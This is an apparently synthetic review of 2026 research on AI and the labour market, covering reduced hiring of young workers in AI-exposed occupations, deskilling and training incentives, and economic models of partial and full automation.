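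Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) caution in a summary published alongside *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that their estimates comparing jobs within the same firm became more sensitive to how they set up the calculation after they improved their data. The estimates still pointed in the same direction.

### Graduate unemployment in summer 2026

If hiring falls, more young people should be looking for work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise using Current Population Survey data up to August 2026. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. This group's unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August, when a new class looks for work, than in the rest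 of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with previous summers rather than with the preceding spring.

Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out anyone who has not looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not searching. Including these "sidelined unemployed" raised the rate by nearly two points, but the broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026.

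The unemployment rate for graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. Fairlie and Wu found that the summer of 2026, when AI agents were already widely available, was not noticeably worse for graduates than the recent past, but they found some evidence that unemployment was higher in 2026 in occupations suited to remote work.

Studies of the whole workforce also find little sign that AI has affected employment. In its regularly updated analysis, the Budget Lab at Yale reported on 14 October 2026 that its measures of AI use were not connected with employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either. Anthropic's March analysis found that unemployment had risen only slightly more in the occupations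 most exposed to AI than in unexposed ones, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

These analyses would miss a small effect. Anthropic estimates that its method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would therefore show a rise in unemployment from 3% to 6% in the most exposed quarter of jobs, a doubling like that of the national rate in the 2007–2009 recession. A fall in the hiring of 23-year-olds would probably be too small to detect. In the payroll sample, workers aged 22 to 25 hold fewer than 10% of jobs, and 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The jobs missing from those occupations therefore amount to less than 1.2% of all employment in the sample, and some of the affected workers will have found other work.

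### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Most American studies compare occupations because their data do not show which firms use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses Danish data that do. It links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of pay and hours. The survey covered eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, so they could have adjusted their staffing in response to AI.

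Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who adopted chatbots with similar workers who did not, looking at how their pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release. The differences were close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction after two years. This was true even of workers who used chatbots every day or reported large time savings.

Chatbot users' work did change, with 85% spending the time they saved on other tasks. About 8% had taken on entirely new tasks where employers did not promote chatbots, compared with 17% where they did. The new tasks included checking what the AI produced and writing rules for its use. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or clerical work, neither of which requires a formal qualification. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 points faster than those of other employed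 workers, though people who change jobs often get a raise whether or not they use AI.

Danish records show the same fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations as American records. But in Denmark, it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline, because if AI were replacing beginners, their employment should have fallen more at the workplaces using it.

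AI could still have reduced hiring if firms without chatbots also held back because they expected to need fewer juniors, but this would be hard to test. The Danish data also end in December 2024 and cover chatbots rather than agents.

American comparisons of firms have so far shown similar or better results. SIEPR cites one study in which employment at firms that bought AI for their staff grew by 10% over the next two years, and another, by economists at the Federal Reserve, that found no sign that adopters advertised fewer jobs. EconoTimes reports a comparison by the consultancy PwC in which the companies most exposed to AI had 52% more staff in 2025 than in 2018, against 36% for the least exposed. PwC excluded companies that closed or left the market, and fast-growing firms may be quicker to buy AI.

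### AI agents and job advertisements

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, November 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion about agents, based on 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 companies listed on American stock markets. Few companies disclose how much they use agents, so the researchers inferred each company's exposure from its share price.

They started with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes its users' requests to more than 400 AI models. It counts the tokens, or fragments of text, that the models process, and it records whether a model ended its reply by calling an outside tool, for example to run a program or search a database. Borri and colleagues treat those replies as agent use and calculate how fast it grows each week. For each company they then estimate

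r = α + β × g + γ × m + ε,

where r is the weekly return on the company's shares, m is the return on the whole stock market and g is the growth in agent use. The last term, ε, is whatever the others leave unexplained. The number β is the company's "agentic beta".

For example, suppose that in some weeks agent use grows 36 points faster than usual, which is one standard deviation. If a company's shares tend to rise by 0.5% more in those weeks than the market's movement would predict, its beta is 0.5/36, or about 0.014. If they tend to do worse than predicted, its beta is negative. A high beta suggests that investors expect the company to gain as agents spread. Companies with higher betas were more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings over the next six months, which suggests that beta reflects a real connection to agents.

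On 29 September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which could work on longer tasks with less supervision. Borri and colleagues took each company's beta from just before the release and tracked its job advertisements afterwards. A company with a beta one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months. That is about 95 fewer advertisements for the average company in the sample, which would post about 2,000 in that time. Beta had not predicted any difference in advertising in the months before the release.

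The decline was mostly in junior and mid-level jobs. The next table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in beta after controlling for each company's general exposure to AI. This control lowers the overall estimate to 4.15%.

| Type of advertisement | Difference in growth over six months |
|---|---|
| Senior posts | −0.4% (indistinguishable from zero) |
| All other posts | −4.5% |
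| Six or more years' experience required | +1.5% (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Less than six years' experience required | −4.9% |
| Expects the worker to use AI tools | −0.2% (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Does not mention using AI tools | −5.2% |

The last two rows are relevant to whether AI is changing the skills employers want, since demand held up where job advertisements asked for people who can use AI. However, these advertisements were only 2.3% of the total, and many firms may expect the skill without mentioning it.

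Other results fit less well with the idea that agents are replacing junior office staff. The fall was about as large in production and transport jobs (2.8%) as in management and professional ones (2.3%), even though AI agents cannot do work such as driving a lorry. Advertisements also fell about as much in occupations that score low for AI exposure as in those that score high. This is hard to reconcile with the payroll study, which finds its gap by ranking occupations on one of the same scales. Perhaps agents let companies run with fewer people of every kind, or perhaps a high beta partly identifies companies that were tightening their budgets anyway. Borri and colleagues reduce this second risk, but do not remove it, by allowing for industry, size, profitability and recent sales growth.

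The researchers also estimated the betas from a period of low usage. In the six months to September 2025, agents on OpenRouter used between 0.6 and 1.8 trillion tokens a month, compared with 371 trillion in September 2026, so a few heavy customers might have caused much of the weekly variation. A company that advertises fewer jobs may still hire as many people.

### Pay

Pay has moved less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed occupations at any age. Average pay can rise when firms stop hiring juniors, because the remaining staff are better paid, so they also looked at people who stayed with the same employer. Their pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not specific to young workers. Starting salaries for young recruits had no clear link with exposure. Borri and colleagues likewise found no fall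 in the salaries that exposed companies advertised.

Base salary leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs such as software engineering. Employers are also reluctant to cut wages and may find it easier to leave a post empty. If the expertise model is right, average pay could stay flat while pay rises in some occupations and falls in others.

### Fitting the findings together

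The main studies measure different things, and some of their results are compatible.

| Source | Data to | Who or what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Employment of Americans aged 22–25, by occupation | 19% shortfall in exposed occupations |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | Unemployment of American graduates aged 22–25 | No significant rise |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Pay and hours of Danish workers in exposed occupations | Average effects within 2% of zero |
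| Borri and colleagues | June 2026 | Job advertisements by listed American companies | 4.73% lower growth per standard deviation of exposure |

Young people who cannot get into an exposed occupation may take a job in another one. Of every 100 jobs that workers aged 22 to 25 held in the payroll sample in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 43 were in the rest. By June 2026 there were about 51 in the most exposed fifths and 47 in the rest, a total of 98. So there can be a 19% shortfall in exposed occupations while employment for the age group is almost unchanged. A graduate who wanted to write software and now manages a shop does not appear in Fairlie and Wu's figures, even if the job makes no use of the degree.

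Totals for whole occupations look normal because of the same offsetting. Employment in exposed occupations grew among workers aged 35 to 49, and this growth hides the losses of a much smaller group.

AI could also have been a minor cause of the decline at first and a larger one later. On the same measure, the payroll gap between the most and least exposed occupations grew from 13 points over 2022–2024 to about 20 by mid-2026. Humlum and Vestergaard's data stop before agents were in common use, while the effect Borri and colleagues report begins in late 2025.

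Danish firms that used AI did not cut more young workers than firms that didn't, which conflicts with the claim that AI had already caused much of the fall in young people's employment by 2024. There is good evidence that American employers have hired fewer beginners into office jobs exposed to AI, and fair evidence that AI has contributed to this since about 2024. There is little evidence that AI has reduced total employment or average pay.

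### Four years of data

Most of the payroll data since 2022 predates the widespread use of AI agents. Agents accounted for 8.5% of the tokens on OpenRouter in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later, while total token use on the platform grew more than twentyfold.

Fairlie and Wu note that 2022 is also a difficult base year because the labour market was still recovering from the pandemic. The payroll gap has since widened from 15% to 19% in eleven months. At that pace, young workers would disappear from exposed occupations by about 2045, but if the widening stopped now, employers would have made a single cut of about a fifth. The data don't show which is more likely.

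Forecasters have misjudged smaller changes to the labour market even when they had more evidence. Anthropic notes that a well-known study classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, and that most of those jobs were still growing at a healthy rate a decade later. Despite decades of data, economists still disagree about how many jobs industrial robots and Chinese imports eliminated.

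Payroll records cannot show why firms hire fewer beginners. The 19% shortfall could mean that firms have automated the tasks beginners used to do, or that they want beginners with different training and have not found them yet.

Data on older workers should help to show how lasting the damage is, because people who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared are now 26 to 29. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment has grown about 5 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If a clear gap appears in that age group over the next few years, today's youngest workers will have missed later jobs as well as their first. If the gap stays among those aged 22 to 25, employers will mostly have made people wait longer to enter these occupations.

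## Effects on beginners, experts and learning at work

AI tools have often raised beginners' output more than experts', yet American employers have hired fewer people aged 22 to 25 into office jobs exposed to AI. Both can happen because a firm's demand for beginners depends on how much they add to what AI and senior staff could do without them. The hiring decline could also leave fewer experts in the future, since people become experts by first working as beginners.

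### Who gained most from the first tools

In one of the first large studies, about 5,000 customer service agents at a software company resolved about 15% more enquiries on average when working with an AI assistant. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* puts the gain at 34% for novices and low-skilled agents, with minimal effects for the most experienced. Noy and Zhang (2023) found large time savings in professional writing, again mostly among the less skilled.

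Programming followed the same pattern. Three large companies, including Microsoft and Accenture, tested an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. It raised the number of completed tasks by 26% among 4,867 developers, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). Senior developers gained only 8–13%, MIT Sloan reports. The researchers never saw the code, so they could not judge its quality.

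AI does not always help weaker performers most. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites an experiment that gave Kenyan small business owners advice from GPT-4. Owners who were already doing well improved their results, while weaker ones did worse.

### Who gains from stronger tools

The early experiments all tested tools that complete a line of code or answer questions in a chat, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out. Later evidence is less favourable to beginners.

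METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on software they knew well. The developers expected AI to make them 20–24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. The early-2025 tools they used were much weaker than those of late 2026. METR's later estimates were too unreliable to establish current gains, according to the blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

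*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, uses software that recognises AI-written code to examine over 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers. AI raised their quarterly output by an estimated 3.6%. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026) reports that novices used AI most, but almost all of the gain went to senior developers. The study was observational, and the number of contributions is a rough measure of output.

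Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied users of Cursor, a programming tool, after an agent became its default way of writing code. According to RDEL's summary, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, organisations with the agent added 39% more changes to their software each week than those without it, although the comparison group had only eight organisations. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience were 6% more likely to accept the agent's code, whereas with older autocomplete tools the less experienced had accepted more. Cursor's own account of the study, Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, adds that experienced developers wrote more plans before coding. The higher acceptance rate is only indirect evidence that experts gain more from agents, because accepting more code does not necessarily mean producing more good software.

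*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that junior developers tend to benefit more than senior developers. Some studies report smaller gains for senior developers, others report no gain or a loss, and one found that only experienced developers benefited.

One explanation is that agents need less help than chatbots. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites theoretical work by Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which AI that cannot work alone mostly helps the least knowledgeable people, while autonomous AI mostly helps the most knowledgeable.

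AI can make a beginner more productive but less employable. In a hypothetical firm, a junior analyst earns $1,200 a week and writes four reports, so each costs the firm $300. With a chatbot, the analyst writes six, at $200 each. The firm then buys an AI agent that lets a senior analyst produce the same report for $100 in time and software. The junior still writes 50% more than before AI, but the firm could now get those six reports for $600, half the junior's wage.

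### Knowledge from books and knowledge from practice

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces *codified knowledge*, which people can write down and teach, more easily than *tacit knowledge*, which they gain through practice and struggle to put into words. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge, so they would face competition from AI first.

To test this, the researchers had a language model use job descriptions to score 7,514 job titles from the payroll records, from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and from 1 to 10 for tacit knowledge. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew more slowly in occupations that relied heavily on codified knowledge. Among older workers, it grew faster in occupations that relied heavily on tacit knowledge.

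After controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for older workers holds, but the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant and so may reflect some other problem that affects graduates. The scores also depend on the instructions given to the model, which classify programming, mathematics and law as codified knowledge, and negotiation and complex problem-solving as tacit. AI agents that can finish a day's programming work already solve some complex problems, so tacit knowledge may protect experienced workers less in future than it has since 2022.

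### Why firms may stop training juniors

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for training in skills that a worker can take to a rival. Professional firms solve this problem by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

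Suppose 100 firms each have one senior, who will retire after the first of two periods. Before AI, a junior's simple work was worth $60,000 to a firm, which paid $50,000 in wages and gave up $5,000 of the senior's time for teaching. AI now does the same work for $20,000, so a firm that hires a junior loses $35,000 in the first period. In the second period, each firm needs a new senior, who would produce $200,000 of work for a wage of $150,000. Trained juniors choose among the 100 firms at random.

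| Who trains a junior | One firm's result in period 1 | Its average result in period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 firms | −$35,000 | +$50,000 | +$15,000 |
| Every firm except this one | 0 | +$49,500 | +$49,500 |
| Only this firm | −$35,000 | +$500 | −$34,500 |
| No firm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training a junior costs a firm $35,000 and brings it an expected $500, because it raises the firm's chance of finding a senior by one percentage point. This is true whatever other firms do, so no firm trains anyone, and in the second period none has a senior. Each firm ends up $15,000 worse off than if all had trained.

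Juniors could solve the problem by accepting less pay. Someone who would otherwise earn $60,000 in the second period gains $90,000 by becoming a senior, so a pay cut of $35,000 in the first period would be worth it. But few people can live on the remaining $15,000, and Ide points out that they cannot easily borrow the difference, because a lender cannot repossess expertise.

### When training still pays

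Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask how far AI can advance before seniors stop gaining from training juniors. Seniors teach gradually, because a junior who already knew everything could leave. In a simplified version of the model, juniors work for no pay and at each moment know just little enough that staying is worth as much as leaving. If people discount the future at a rate of r a year, training that lasts T years is worth

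T × y × e^(−rT)

to the senior, where y is a trained expert's yearly output and e is Euler's number, about 2.718. This is largest when T = 1/r, which is five years if r is 20%. The junior then starts out producing y/e, or 37% of an expert's output.

In this version, AI has no effect if it can do less than 37% of an expert's work on its own. Above that threshold, juniors have to start at a higher level to be useful, which leaves them with less to learn and less reason to work for low pay.

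| Output of AI alone, as a share of an expert's | Length of training | Senior's gain, in years of an expert's output |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 years | 1.84 |
| 50% | 3.5 years | 1.73 |
| 70% | 1.8 years | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.5 years | 0.47 |

If hiring and teaching a junior cost as much as one year of an expert's output, firms would stop training once AI reached about 77%.

Garicano and Rayo define the *expertise leverage ratio* as an expert's output divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it altogether. AI lowers the ratio by doing more of the work alone and raises it by making experts more productive. If AI alone does half of an expert's old work, the ratio is 2, but if it also doubles what the expert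 can produce, the ratio is 4. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes these effects as a race. A law firm could work out its own ratio only if it knew what AI would produce without its lawyers, which few firms are likely to measure.

### Learning from worse teachers

Ide shows that automation can damage training even if firms hire as many juniors as before. In his model, juniors acquire the skill of the expert they work for. More of them want to work for the best experts than those experts have time to supervise, and because wages cannot fall below zero, pay cannot drop far enough to deter the excess applicants. When machines take over some of the juniors' tasks, each of the best experts needs fewer juniors, and the others work for weaker experts. Output rises immediately, but the next generation is less skilled.

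Suppose 40 juniors work for experts with a skill level of 10 and 20 work for experts with a skill level of 6. If each junior reaches the level of the expert they work for, the next generation's average skill is 8.7. If automation moves 20 juniors from the better experts to the weaker ones, the average falls to 7.3, although all 60 still have jobs.

The opposite can happen if automation saves the best experts enough supervision time to run more projects and so take on more juniors in total. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but no data yet track the juniors to their new employers, and the evidence that graduates are joining smaller firms is anecdotal.

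### Learning to program with AI

Juniors who keep their jobs may also learn less if AI does the difficult parts of their work. Shen and Tamkin tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

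The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them more.

Quiz scores varied widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant.

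| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

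The people who learned most took only a few minutes longer than those who handed everything over to the AI. But the groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The experiment also lasted about an hour and used an older model.

The gap might widen over months, or the programmers might catch up. The closest evidence is from *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026). Students with AI scored 89% on a set of tasks, against 69% for those without, but remembered less of the material afterwards (41% against 53%). This gap in recall was just as large two days later.

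*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) presents a simple model in which skill depends on both effort and AI use. Learners who make an effort gain more skill as they use more AI, while those who make no effort gain none, however much the AI produces. Both look equally productive while they have the AI. The paper cites a study in which AI route suggestions made low-skilled taxi drivers more productive without making them more skilled.

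### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Using AI may weaken skills that doctors already have. A Polish study compared 19 doctors' colonoscopies before and after their clinics introduced AI software that marks possible polyps. In examinations done without the software, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a warning sign rather than proof, because something else may have changed between the two periods.

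Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists carried out 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
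|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. Once it was gone, their results were not significantly different from before, after allowing for differences between patients.

The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. But their evidence on beginners is thin, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The beginners also had about 17 months more experience by then and might have been expected to improve, so AI could have slowed their learning without making them worse.

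### Whether a shortage of experts will come

AI might train people faster than simple work did. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than in a well-taught class. The tutor made them do the reasoning instead of giving them the answer. But the test came straight after the lessons, so it did not show whether the learning lasted, and an assistant that an employer buys to save time is unlikely to withhold answers.

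Firms could also change how they train people. Kellogg Insight mentions contracts that require juniors to work for lower pay for a period after training, and government grants or loans. In the example of the 100 firms, a contract that kept at least 70% of juniors with the firm that trained them would make training profitable, but those juniors would give up the chance of a better offer. Employers could also occasionally test juniors without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* predicts that expecting such a test would encourage juniors to practise properly.

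A shortage of senior workers might partly correct itself, because it would raise their pay and make training more attractive. Ide cites a 2026 model by Friebel and co-authors in which firms freeze junior hiring, and hiring then swings up and down before it stabilises. In professions where training takes ten years, each swing could leave a shortage of trained workers that lasts a decade.

The shortage of senior workers would do little harm if AI could do their work by then. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while physicians scored 76% with its help and 74% without. Real patients are harder to diagnose than written cases, but models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.

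The decision to train therefore depends on how likely firms are to still need human experts. In the two-period example, a trained senior produces $140,000 more than the same person would in another job, and training costs $35,000. Training is worthwhile for the economy if the chance that firms still need seniors is above 25%. But a single firm without a contract to keep its juniors would not train them even if it were certain to need seniors, because its own return would still be only $500.

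## Long-run models of partial and complete automation

Whether ten years of training is worthwhile depends partly on how much work people will still be needed for when it ends. Economists have modelled economies in which AI does most or all tasks. In these models, pay can keep rising while some essential tasks still need people, because those tasks limit the economy's total output and become more valuable. Once machines can do every task, a worker's pay depends on what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

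### Weak links

A *weak link* is an essential task that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the American economy around this idea. If Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, as in the basic task model. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in their March 2026 draft.

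With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). An economy with two tasks that does 10 units of each has an output of 5. If a machine doubles the first task to 20 units, output rises to 6.7. If the machine can do an unlimited amount of the first task, output rises only to 10, because the economy still does just 10 units of the second.

The same reasoning gives the benefit of making any real task unlimited. In a competitive economy, the share of income that goes to a task is s = (Yᵢ/Y)^((σ−1)/σ), and the shares of all tasks add up to 1. The exponent is negative when σ is below 1, so a task's term in the sum falls to zero as its quantity grows without limit. The remaining terms add up to 1 − s of the old total, and output becomes

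new Y = old Y × (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0.5 the multiplier is 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. The table gives the multiplier for larger groups of tasks, and its second row is roughly the work someone could do remotely on a computer.

| Share of income going to the tasks AI makes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
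|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a gain of 19% for half of all inputs, which matches the first column. Ordinary American growth of 2% a year would produce the same gain in less than nine years. The calculation leaves out the extra investment and research that higher income would pay for, but the simulations described below include them.

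The answer depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's best evidence that σ is low is that the share of business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If cheap computing could easily substitute for other tasks, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for σ, because the estimates include the effect of machines taking over new tasks.

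### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also used the model to estimate how much past growth came from automation. Between 1950 and 2023, productivity in American private business (output for a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.2% a year. They split this into two parts:

productivity growth = improvement in people and other sources + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people.

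The first part came to −0.1% a year at most. The second was about 1.3% a year, because machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, and capital's share averaged 35%. People's measured improvement may seem too low because the official figures already remove the effect of longer schooling. Jones and Tonetti point out that a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing an essay than a graduate was in 1950.

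They then calculated that at least 87% of the productivity growth would have disappeared if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 while existing machines kept improving. The tasks machines did would have become so cheap that hardly any income went to them, and further improvements would have made little difference. Most growth came from handing more tasks to machines that were improving quickly.

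The weakest part of the estimate is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its answers, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation went half as fast, the machines' estimated lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and automation explains very little growth. Changing σ matters less. The lost growth is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, where productivity would have fallen.

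### Simulated growth to 2075

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, part of output funds research, which improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant 2%. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model stops being usable around that date.

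These figures come from the March draft, which warned that the numbers could change, and Jones and Tonetti released a further version in November 2026. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), the slides for a talk in May, already showed somewhat faster growth, reaching 13% a year by 2040 in the computer-industry case instead of about 10%.

Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly automation feeds back on itself. In the model, the strength of the feedback is roughly

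(people's yearly improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of output,

where x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. On past patterns x is 1.7%, so the result is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1. In the computer industry x is about 4% and the result is about 2. Above 1, growth explodes. The exact value on past patterns is 0.95, just below the threshold, and growth would climb very slowly towards 19% a year.

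Long-run outcomes also depend on what happens to the last few unautomated tasks. This cannot be determined from past data, so Jones and Tonetti simulated three scenarios.

| Who does the last tasks | Growth in the long run | Labour share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| People keep 3% of tasks for ever | Falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve | Rises towards 100% |
| People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Rises slowly on past patterns, explodes in the computer-industry case | Stays at about 64% |
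| Machines do everything from some date onwards | Explodes | Falls to zero |

In the first outcome, workers receive nearly all income even though machines do 97% of tasks. The tasks machines do become almost free, as computing did, and people spend their money on what is still scarce. If past patterns hold, growth follows nearly the same path for the next 75 years whichever outcome is coming, so someone who starts work in 2026 could retire before it is clear which one it will be.

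### Critics who expect faster automation

Coey (2026) observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists and AI researchers often disagree about growth because they disagree about weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that σ stops mattering for workers once the weak links are no longer human labour. On this view, general-purpose robots will match a typical person around the end of the decade, and by about 2030 AI will outperform people at every task that growth needs. Growth would then reach at least 30% a year by 2040, and the remaining limits would be things like energy.

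Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, before generative AI could have had much effect, so they may have missed a change in the trend. But the date for capable robots is a forecast, and Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since the US military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough, so the dispute is mostly about speed.

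Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Jones, who has been on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic since June 2026, thinks growth could eventually pass 5% a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links, according to 冷眸 (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of one of his articles.

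### Pay when automation is gradual, fast or complete

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models how wages change as machines take over increasingly complex tasks. In the model, wages depend on whether investment, which gives each worker more machines to work with, keeps pace with automation, which crowds people into fewer tasks.

A simple case shows how the race works. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a machine does as much as a worker at any task it can do. If machines can do a share a of tasks, and there are K machines and L workers, then

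Y = 1/(a²/K + (1 − a)²/L) and W = ((1 − a) × Y/L)²,

as long as there are enough machines to do all the tasks they are capable of. If there are too few, people do some of those tasks too, and both workers and machines earn 1. The numbers in the table are invented, and a wage of 1 is what people would earn if there were no machines at all.

| Situation | Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage |
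|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Gradual automation with plenty of investment | 60% | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Further automation with the same investment | 80% | 9 | 9 | 3.24 |
| Fast automation before investment catches up | 80% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Complete automation | 100% | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Wages rise at first, start to fall while output is still growing, and end at 1. After that, a tenfold increase in machines raises output per worker from 10 to 91 but leaves the wage at 1, because workers and machines have become interchangeable.

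Korinek and Suh conclude that wages could rise for ever if there were always enough tasks too complex for machines. If there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do, wages collapse once machines reach it, and they may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. In the fourth row of the table, wages fall earlier because too many workers are available for the 20% of tasks that only people still do.

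### When computing can replace any worker

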